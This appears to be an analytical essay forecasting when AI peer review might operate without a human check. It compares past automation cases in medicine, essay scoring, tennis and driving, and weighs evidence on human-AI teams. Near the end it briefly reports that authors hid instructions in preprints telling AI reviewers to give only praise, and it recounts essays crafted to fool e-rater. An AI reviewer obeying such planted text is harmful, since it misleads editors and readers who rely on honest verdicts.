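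Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out a second problem, which is that the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Applied to artificial general intelligence in 1956, with each year counted as a trial, it would have implied a 91% chance of success within ten years. With each month counted as a trial, the figure would have been 99%.

Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a more realistic first-trial probability, chosen by looking at reference classes. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is:

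1 / (N + n / v)

The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the special case where v = 1 and N = 2. When v = 1, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a class with a median wait of 19 years corresponds to N = 20.

| Chance in the first year | Chance next year after 3 failures | Chance next year after 70 failures |
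|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/5 | 1/72 |
| 1/20 | 1/23 | 1/90 |
| 1/300 | 1/303 | 1/370 |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of starting year changes the estimate 14-fold, but with a first-year chance of 1/300 it hardly matters. The hard part is then choosing the first-year chance. Davidson's central estimate of it for artificial general intelligence was 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. His full analysis gave an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

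A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" with a probability anyone could estimate. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical trials, but argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs and that a more realistic model would give similar ones. For peer review, the more important limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AI already is. AI has already matched human reviewers on several parts of the job, so a number from this table can only be a starting point.

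A reference class can at least determine the starting year. If we measure its waits from first supervised use, we have to measure the wait for peer review the same way, which rules out starting in 1956.

### Which cases count as similar

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a rodeo where 99% of the whole crowd failed to pay, compared with 10% of the boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout there. The chance that he failed to pay could be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group we put him in, and the data don't determine which group to use.

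Peer review fits into several groups of past cases. It resembles essay marking because the machine judges written work, reading medical scans because a wrong verdict can do harm, and plagiarism screening because journals would adopt it. The wait for use without human oversight may differ greatly between these groups. A narrower group is more similar to peer review but has fewer cases, and no past case is exactly like it.

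Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks for someone who makes thousands of forecasts, because if two models often disagree, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong. A forecast about peer review is a one-off, so it can't be tested this way. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, so calling the answer a credence doesn't avoid it.

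The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts mostly recall surprises and memorable successes. A machine that replaced experts is easier to remember than a pilot scheme that ended quietly after two years. Davidson had this problem with a list of 11 ambitious technologies, which took a median of 75 years to develop. All 11 had succeeded, so Davidson used a more cautious estimate to allow for failures missing from the list.

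### Whether old waits are too long

Many past cases involved a machine built for one narrow judgement task. Its makers had to spend years collecting data and designing and improving the system, and none of that work helped with the next task. A general-purpose model can attempt a peer review without being built for that task, and each new model may improve at hundreds of judgement tasks at once. On this argument, estimates based on past waiting times would be too long.

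Davidson makes a similar correction for the distant past, when progress was much slower. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, Davidson counts the period from 5000 BC to 1956 as 139 to 220 modern years. If every year counted equally, a search for general intelligence that began in 5000 BC would have nearly 7,000 years of failure behind it, and success next year would seem extremely unlikely.

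But engineering may not have been what took the time in past cases. An institution that drops a human check needs someone to accept liability for mistakes. Medical journals' guidance, for instance, still makes humans responsible for anything AI helps to produce. The institution may also need new rules, insurance and a way to appeal. Committees have to approve such changes, and they don't meet more often when models improve.

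Both sides could be right about different parts of the wait. Suppose a machine took 12 years to become good enough to work alone, and the institution took 7 more to let it, for a total of 19. If AI now improves four times as fast as that machine did, the wait becomes 3 + 7 = 10 years. If the original split was 4 and 15, the wait becomes 1 + 15 = 16 years. A forecaster should therefore record both parts wherever the history allows, and shorten only the first. The gap between readiness and adoption then stays the same.

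Recent cases could show whether waits are getting shorter, but the finished ones will look fast even if nothing has changed, because any case that began in 2020 and has already finished took six years at most. The fair test is to draw separate Kaplan-Meier curves for older and newer cases, including the unfinished ones, and compare them over the same first few years.

### Choosing the classes in advance

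A forecaster who already knows how long past cases took can reach almost any date by choosing which class of cases to use, perhaps without noticing. Britain's transport department limited this choice for construction projects by sorting them into fixed categories, such as roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels. It published the percentage to add to estimates in each category, so the promoter of a tram line couldn't use the figure for roads.

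Nobody has published such categories for automated judgement, so forecasters have to fix their own. A workable order is:

1. Define the events that start and end a wait, and say how to treat abandoned cases.
2. Write two to four classes as rules, such as "tasks in which a machine's grade replaced a trained examiner's", without naming examples.
3. Give each class a weight and a reason for it.
4. State any adjustment, such as a discount for faster AI, and the evidence that would justify it.
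5. Date the document and show it to someone else.
6. Only then search for cases, using lists that other people compiled for other purposes where possible, and include every case that fits.

Most forecasters will already know a few famous cases, so it helps if one person writes the rules and another looks up the waits. The forecaster should report the result for each class as well as the weighted average. If one class gives 8 years and another gives 40, an average of 24 hides the disagreement. If a class turns out to be badly drawn, the forecaster can change it, but should publish the old estimate next to the new one.

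## How long machines took to judge without a human check

For each past example, a forecaster can measure the time from the machine's first supervised use to its first use without a human check. The end date depends on how much of the job the machine must do alone, because most institutions began by letting it handle only the easiest cases unchecked, and several have never gone further. In medicine, the recorded date is usually when a regulator gave permission, so the first unchecked use may have come a little later.

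### Pap smears

In a Pap test, a technician checks a slide of cervical cells for signs of cancer. The first machine built to do this was the Cytoanalyzer. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Applications in Next Generation Cytopathology* dates it to 1952, while *A screening assistance system for cervical cytology of squamous cell atypia* gives 1957 and puts its accuracy at 36.6%. It mistook clumps of blood cells and overlapping cells for abnormal ones. Engineers in Britain and Japan tried similar machines, but none reached clinics.

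The company NeoPath did better with AutoPap. In September 1995 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, approved it as a second check on slides, according to beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record. NeoPath then asked to let the machine clear some slides by itself. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA panel turned this down in September 1996, and that NeoPath came back with new data on about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than standard practice at the time in a trial at five laboratories. The panel then voted 8–0 in favour, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. From 5 May 1998, up to 25% of slides needed no human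 reading, according to beudamed.

AutoPap therefore went from supervised to unsupervised use in under three years, but only for a quarter of the work, and that share has not since grown to cover all of it. Bengtsson and Malm (2014), in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, judged that commercial systems had done little to reduce the cost of screening. This is to be expected, since a laboratory that skips its easiest slides still needs technicians for the rest. Some newer products have returned to human review. The FDA describes one called Genius, whose AI picks out suspicious cells for a person to interpret.

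### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a doctor reads the trace for signs of damage or an irregular rhythm. American researchers wrote the first programs to read ECGs around 1960, and hospitals were using such programs by the early 1970s. Most modern ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis, which a doctor is still supposed to confirm.

Computer programs that interpret electrocardiograms were close to expert level by 1991. Willems and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases in which other evidence had established the diagnosis. The median program was right 69.7% of the time and the median cardiologist 76.3%. The best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists.

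Hospitals have probably kept the human check partly because a cardiologist can confirm a normal ECG very quickly and American insurers pay for the reading. They would gain little by dropping the doctor, and they would risk a lot because a program has to choose among many possible diagnoses, some of them emergencies.

Machines do read heart rhythms without a human check in one situation. Since about 1980, automated defibrillators have decided whether a collapsed person needs an electric shock. The decision is a single yes or no, and waiting for a doctor could kill the patient. Counting this as ECG reading would make the wait for unchecked machine reading about ten years, instead of more than 50 and still going. It seems better to treat it as a separate task, because the defibrillator doesn't replace the cardiologist who reads a full trace.

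### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness, so patients need regular screening. Researchers were training neural networks on retinal photographs by 1996. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that reads the photographs in an ordinary doctor's office. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), its result is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in 12 months. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* dates the application to 12 January, so the FDA took about three months to decide.

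The trial behind it set its targets in advance. Abràmoff and Lavin, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report these results:

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased patients detected (sensitivity) | 85% | 87.2% |
| Share of healthy patients cleared (specificity) | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The software could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Ophthalmologists detect between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System*. Those ophthalmologists weren't examining the trial's patients, so their figures are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

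The way clinics use the result also limits the harm from mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 and miss 13, and it would also refer about 84 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an extra appointment. The 13 missed patients should be screened again a year later, when most will probably still be treatable.

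Abràmoff and Lavin call IDx-DR the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. By then, AutoPap had been screening slides without a human reader for 20 years, but it could only clear easy slides as normal, whereas IDx-DR gives both positive and negative results.

Permission didn't quickly lead to wide use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI screening of this kind in roughly five years, though the US has tens of millions of diabetics. Payment was one obstacle. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was still working out how to pay for such software in 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a proposed payment category for 2027 that would cover retinal AI and programs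 that read ECGs.

### Normal chest X-rays

Researchers had a computer measuring hearts on chest X-rays by 1964. No product gained European certification to report on chest X-rays without a human check until March 2022, six years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. That product, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a report only when it finds nothing abnormal, as Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* explains. Radiologists read the remaining X-rays. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* argues that "partial autonomy" would be a fairer description.

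In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit starts its explanation of the restriction with the subjectivity of radiologists, who can agree that an X-ray is normal far more easily than on how to describe an abnormal one.

Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots lasting over a year, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to company figures in AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. The published tests came afterwards. In a Finnish test on 10,000 X-rays, described by Oxipit (2022), ChestLink had 99.8% sensitivity but only 36.4% specificity, so it left nearly two-thirds of the normal X-rays for a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that a Danish team then tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals around Copenhagen, and it correctly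 cleared 120 of them, or 7.8%.

That is a very small share of a radiologist's work. ChestLink's makers made it safer by having it decide only the cases where it was nearly certain, which also limits how much labour it saves. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* still describes ChestLink as clearing only normal X-rays in which it has high confidence.

### Prescriptions in Utah

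Utah is now trying to remove the human check in planned stages, which makes it the best-documented case. In 2024 the state created an office that can suspend particular rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that the program worked without physician involvement, but that described the plan. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases:

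1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a physician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Physicians review a random sample.

Human oversight would largely end in the second phase, though a pharmacist could still refer a renewal to a physician before handing over the drug.

The state wrote its letter because 11 of the 14 members of its medical board had objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every decision.

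TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives state figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and usually wanted more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. Without the check, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician wasn't yet ready to approve. Before the launch, Doctronic had reported that its AI matched physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The two figures measure different things, but the drop is a good reason not to treat a company's own test as a forecast of results in ordinary use.

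The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, when the program was still in its first phase. To leave that phase, Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total, but the requirement later rose to 250 in each group of drugs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

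Other companies have different thresholds. Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further than the others because its AI writes new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. Nolla could therefore be prescribing without a physician checking every prescription within months, if at least 95% of its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions and it hands over every case that it should.

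A hundred patients is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no such error in the first 100. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but the state says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Dropping a human check is less risky for an institution that can restore it quickly, and Utah has also made that easy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue. In the newer pilots, a serious failure brings back full human review.

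### Essays and language tests

Essay scoring is the closest of these cases to peer review. Ellis Page described a grading program in *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer* (1966). The program measured features such as an essay's length and number of commas, then weighted them to match human grades. Its grades agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

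It took another 33 years for a major test to use such a program. One obstacle was that students wrote by hand, so someone had to type their essays into a computer. In February 1999 the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, replaced one of its two human raters with a program called e-rater. If the program and the remaining human differed by more than a point, another person read the essay. In 2009 the publisher Pearson introduced PTE Academic, an English test for people who want to study abroad, in which software alone scored both writing and speech.

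These programs could match human grades without judging an essay's content, and people learned to exploit that. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues invited experts to write essays that would fool the program. One contributor wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and received the top score. In 2025, after sixteen years of unsupervised scoring, Pearson announced that people would again help to score the content of some answers, partly because candidates were reciting memorised templates.

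### Tennis lines

Tennis adopted the Hawk-Eye camera system in March 2006 to settle disputes. Line judges still made the calls, but a player could challenge one, and the umpire had to accept the computer's result. Hawk-Eye's results were therefore final from the first day, but they decided only a few balls per match.

Replacing the line judges themselves took longer. A small tournament for young players in Milan did it in 2017. The US Open replaced them on most courts in 2020 to reduce the number of people on site during the pandemic, the Australian Open replaced them on every court in 2021, and Wimbledon waited until 2025. The technology had been good enough for years, and much of the delay came from cost and tradition. The French Open kept its line judges after the other three major tournaments had dropped theirs, partly because the ball leaves a mark on clay that an umpire can inspect.

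During a match at Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off part of the electronic line-calling system, which then missed three calls. There were no line judges on court, so only the chair umpire could step in. The umpire made two of the calls, but stopped play after the third and had the point replayed. An institution that removes the human check may also lose most of the people who could take over when the machine fails.

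### Loans, insurance claims and arbitration

Lenders have used statistical scores to judge borrowers since the late 1950s, and by the 1990s software was approving many applications on its own. The first unsupervised decision can't be dated precisely because each lender changed its procedures without announcing it. Credit is still a useful precedent because lenders learn within months or years which borrowers stop paying, and can correct the formula. But they don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, just as a journal learns little about the papers it rejects.

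In December 2016, the American insurer Lemonade paid a claim for a stolen coat within three seconds. The company lets software approve simple claims but leaves refusals to people. Wrongly refusing a claim is riskier than wrongly paying one, because it can bring a lawsuit rather than a small loss.

Arbitration looks much more like an editor's work, since an arbitrator reads both sides' documents and writes a reasoned decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties had agreed to settle on documents alone. Even within this narrow scope, a human arbitrator still reviews the AI's draft decision, can change it, and signs it. Courts enforce these decisions, so the Association has a strong reason to keep a responsible person's name on each one.

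### Driverless taxis

Driving is a useful comparison because companies deliberately removed the human supervisor. It isn't an expert judgement task in the sense used here, because a crash quickly shows that something went wrong. Waymo began carrying members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017 with an employee at the wheel, ready to take over. In October 2020 it opened a service without that employee in a limited part of the area.

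When the employee supervising a car took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened otherwise, so it had a running estimate of how many accidents the supervisor was preventing. Large comparisons with human drivers' crash records came only in 2023, after Waymo had removed the supervisor. That year its rival Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise never returned to driverless service. Companies can remove a human check too early, and a single bad accident can then shut down the whole program.

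### The waiting times

| Task | First demonstration | First strong test | First supervised use | First use without a check | Scope of that use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smears | 1957 | 1997 | 1995 | 1998 | Up to 25% of slides |
| ECGs | About 1960 | 1991 | About 1970 | None | |
| Diabetic eye screening | 1996 | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | One disease, both verdicts |
| Chest X-rays | 1964 | 2022 | About 2021 | 2022 | Clearly normal X-rays |
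| Prescriptions | 2025 | None | 2026 | None known | |
| Essays | 1966 | 1995 | 1999 | 2009 | A whole English test |
| Tennis lines | 2001 | 2005 | 2006 | 2006 | Challenged calls; all calls from 2017 |
| Arbitration | 2025 | None | 2025 | None known | |
| Driverless taxis | 2005 | 2023 | 2017 | 2020 | Part of the Phoenix area |

For diabetic eye screening, supervised use means the trial. Credit and insurance are missing because their dates are too vague.

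The Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps unfinished cases in the calculation, gives very different results depending on whether a machine has to take over part of the task or all of it. For part of the task, the medical waits are one year for eyes and X-rays and three years for Pap smears, while ECGs are unfinished after 56 years and prescriptions after less than one. Prescriptions drop out of the calculation before the first year ends, leaving four cases. Two of those finish at one year, so the share still supervised falls to 0.50. Pap smears, one of the two remaining cases, finish at three years, so the share falls to 0.25 and stays there because ECGs are still unfinished.

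Eye screening is the only medical case counted as finished, meaning that machines do the whole task without a human check. Outside medicine, essay scoring took 10 years to reach that point and tennis line calling took 11. Driverless taxis are unfinished after nine years because they still drive only in chosen areas.

| | Median wait, part of the task | Median wait, whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | 1 year | None; 75% still supervised |
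| Other cases | 3 years | 10 years |

Institutions have often let a machine decide some cases within a few years of first trying it, but they have seldom let it take over the whole job. This gap between the columns is more informative than any single number in them.

Each group has only four or five cases, so one different choice can change a median a good deal. The medical figure for part of a task is almost certainly too short, because companies pay for large trials only when they expect to pass, and failures are easy to forget. PAPNET, a rival to AutoPap that also won FDA approval for rechecking slides, is no longer sold in the US, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, did at least as well as specialists in a blind comparison published in 1979, but no hospital adopted it for routine care. Adding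 two abandoned cases, counted as never finishing, would raise the median from one year to three.

The length of the wait depends even more on when the count starts. Counted from the first demonstration, the median wait in medicine before a machine judged part of a task without a human check is 41 years. Pap smears took 41 years, and 38 of them passed before the machine had any approved use. *Automatic screening of cervical cells using block image processing* attributes the early failure to false alarms. Those 38 years went mostly to engineering, which general-purpose AI models may shorten a great deal. ECG programs were usable after about ten years, but humans have kept checking their results for more than fifty.

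### How peer review compares

In nearly all the cases with short waits, the machine did only a narrow part of the job, judging the cases that were easiest for it while a person handled the rest. An obvious candidate in peer review is the roughly 45% of submissions that editors reject without review. Some of these are probably as clear-cut as a normal X-ray. The NeurIPS committees mostly agreed on rejections, and an AI that rejected only the weakest papers should disagree with editors even less often than the committees disagreed with each other. Nobody has yet shown what share of submissions an AI could reject at an error rate that editors would accept.

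Mistakes in peer review are much harder to discover. A taxi company learns about a mistake at once and a lender within a year or two, but a journal may never find out that it rejected an important paper. This is the biggest difference from the cases where machines quickly began judging without a human check, and it matters more for automating all of peer review than for automating the easy part. An editor can check a sample of 200 automatic rejections for mistakes, but sampling doesn't help much where editors themselves disagree.

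Appeals take fairly little effort. An author who thinks the AI misjudged a paper can ask an editor to look at it or submit it to another journal, which delays the paper by some weeks. If a journal's AI rejected 450 papers and a tenth of the authors appealed, an editor would have to read 45 papers instead of 450. People with bad papers would appeal too, but a journal could limit failed appeals, as tennis limits a player's failed challenges. But appeals correct only wrong rejections, because no author will appeal against a wrong acceptance.

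Liability probably matters less in peer review than it did in medicine. Doctronic needed malpractice insurance, and Utah requires a physician's name on every prescription, because a mistake can injure a patient, who may sue. A scientist whose paper is wrongly rejected has few grounds to sue. Accepting a false result is more serious, especially in medicine, and journals' rules still make people responsible for what gets published. Both appeals and liability suggest that unsupervised rejection will come well before unsupervised acceptance.

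The time a human check takes may explain more than any of these. Doctors still confirm ECGs partly because it takes them little time. Refereeing a paper takes hours, and conferences are running short of referees, so they have a stronger reason to drop the check than hospitals ever had with ECGs, whether or not the AI is ready.

Essay scoring, by contrast, is a reason for caution, because authors can tailor their writing to the machine that judges it, which isn't possible with an X-ray. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their preprints telling AI reviewers to give only praise. Journals can easily filter out hidden text, but it is harder to stop authors from running a paper through the same AI model until it gets a favourable review. That could make an AI reviewer that worked well in a trial less reliable once authors know its verdict is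 final.

Peer review's first official use of AI under human supervision was at AAAI-26, whose AI reviews date from 2025, and no major venue is known to have dropped the human check in the year since. For part of the task, the share of cases still supervised halves between the first and third years, from 0.50 to 0.25 in medicine and from 0.75 to 0.375 elsewhere. Both groups therefore give an even chance that some venue drops the check by the end of 2028. That is probably too early, given how many failures the list leaves out, though the shortage of referees is a reason to expect it sooner. For the whole task, the median outside medicine gives a date of 2035, and the medical cases give no median. Essay scoring deserves the most weight here because it is the only finished case in which a machine took over judging written work, and even there the publisher later brought people back.

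## Deciding when the human check can go

The readiness date for peer review is when removing the human check would no longer make results worse. That depends on how much the human checkers help as well as on the AI's accuracy. Checkers may still be needed to catch a very accurate AI's rare mistakes, but a fairly inaccurate AI can be ready if its checkers do more harm than good.

### What a check has to achieve

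A human checker corrects some of the AI's wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns some of its right ones. The check is worth keeping if the corrections outweigh the new errors by enough to justify the checker's time.

Suppose an AI gives the wrong verdict on 5% of papers. An editor who checks every paper catches 40% of those errors but also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct verdicts. For every 100 papers:

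- errors corrected: 5 × 0.40 = 2.0
- correct verdicts spoiled: 95 × 0.02 = 1.9

The editor is 20 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a correct one, but correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. Checking 1,000 papers therefore produces a net gain of one correct verdict. If each check takes an hour and the editor's time costs $50 an hour, the journal pays $50,000 for that extra verdict.

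A small change in the AI's error rate makes a large difference:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 100 papers | Correct verdicts spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |

With this editor, the check stops helping once the AI's error rate falls to 0.02 / (0.40 + 0.02), or 4.8%. In practice, the editor's rates would change as the AI improves. A better AI probably makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch, but the editor may learn to overturn its judgements less often.

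A journal can run this test without knowing the AI's error rate. It only needs to know how often the editor is right when overturning the AI, which here is 2.0 times out of 3.9, or 51%. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overturning the AI improves the results when the editor is right more than half the time. If accepting a bad paper does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the editor needs to be right more than 25% of the time when overturning acceptances, but more than 75% when overturning rejections. A journal could therefore be ready to stop checking rejections well before acceptances.

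The check also doesn't have to cover every paper. Suppose half of the AI's errors are in the 10 papers out of 100 about which it is least confident. If the editor checks only those 10, they correct 1.0 errors and spoil 0.15 correct verdicts, for a net gain of 0.85. That is over eight times the gain from checking all 100, for a tenth of the work, because on the other 90 papers the editor spoils more verdicts than they correct.

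No published trial seems to have measured these rates for editors who check AI verdicts on papers, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

### Whether people improve AI verdicts

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early review of this question, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

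The result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the pattern using the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
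| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it don't and so override the AI when it is right.

This suggests that readiness might come at about the same time as parity, or even slightly before it. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's advice and then made the decision. An editor who steps in only when an AI verdict looks wrong might do less damage. In addition, some participants were students or online crowdworkers, who had less expertise to contribute than a referee.

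Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea of giving an editor only the papers or questions the AI handles poorly.

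Medical diagnosis is closer to refereeing, because experts weigh incomplete evidence and explain their conclusions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. Access helped the physicians little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

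Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this with a better procedure. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results, though the abstract gives 90%. The differences between the AI and the teams were not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 responses. The procedure seems to have removed most of the harm from adding a physician, but the results showed no sign that the physician improved on the AI.

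When the AI went second in the trial, it could see the physician's answers, and the transcripts suggested that these influenced its assessment, which was meant to be independent. An editor who reads the AI's verdict before the paper could be influenced in the same way.

Checkers also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. A journal that measured its editors' catch rate in the first month could be badly wrong about the second year.

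It is hard to tell from this study which radiologists were right. Radiologists diagnosed some patients with a clot that the AI had not found. When those patients had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the new scans. But treatment could have dissolved the clot in the meantime, and fewer than 4% of all patients came back for another scan.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors use evidence of this kind to argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a mental task, having a physician correct it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians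 have to stay in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

The essay's argument is plausible for written cases, but most of its evidence comes from simulations. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that two of the essay's authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians. But most of the studies used models now far out of date, and stronger AI makes it harder for a person to add anything.

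In the closest experiment to removing human reviewers, ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers and papers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed limited AI help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the difference in policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But people made the judgements under both policies, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them.

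### How long people could still help chess engines

Chess has the longest record of people helping machines that could already beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The JAMA essay puts the last win by an unaided human over an unaided computer in 2005, and the point at which AI alone overtook the best human-AI teams in 2017, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026)

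The 2017 date is doubtful. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, written after DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten a leading engine, still described a person with an engine and a large library of prepared openings as the strongest player in the world. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning games as late as 2017 with ideas the engines of the time had missed. But after neural network engines arrived, strong tournaments began to end without any wins. Edwards won the world championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

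Draws between two people using engines don't prove that the people contribute nothing, since good play by both sides usually leads to a draw. But human help had clearly become less valuable by the early 2020s. The gap between parity and readiness was therefore between 12 years (2005 to 2017) and about 25 years.

That is much longer than the medical trials suggest, probably because of who did the checking. Correspondence players were specialists who had spent years learning where engines go wrong, and they took days over each decision. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases and were using an unfamiliar tool. A journal that gives an editor ten minutes to check an AI verdict may be ready to drop the check long before one that pays an expert to spend a day on it.

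### The Baumann study

In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues make the most detailed case for keeping people in peer review. They argue that an automated system must at least preserve the variety of opinions among human reviewers and resist attempts to game it. They present evidence that current AI reviewers do neither.

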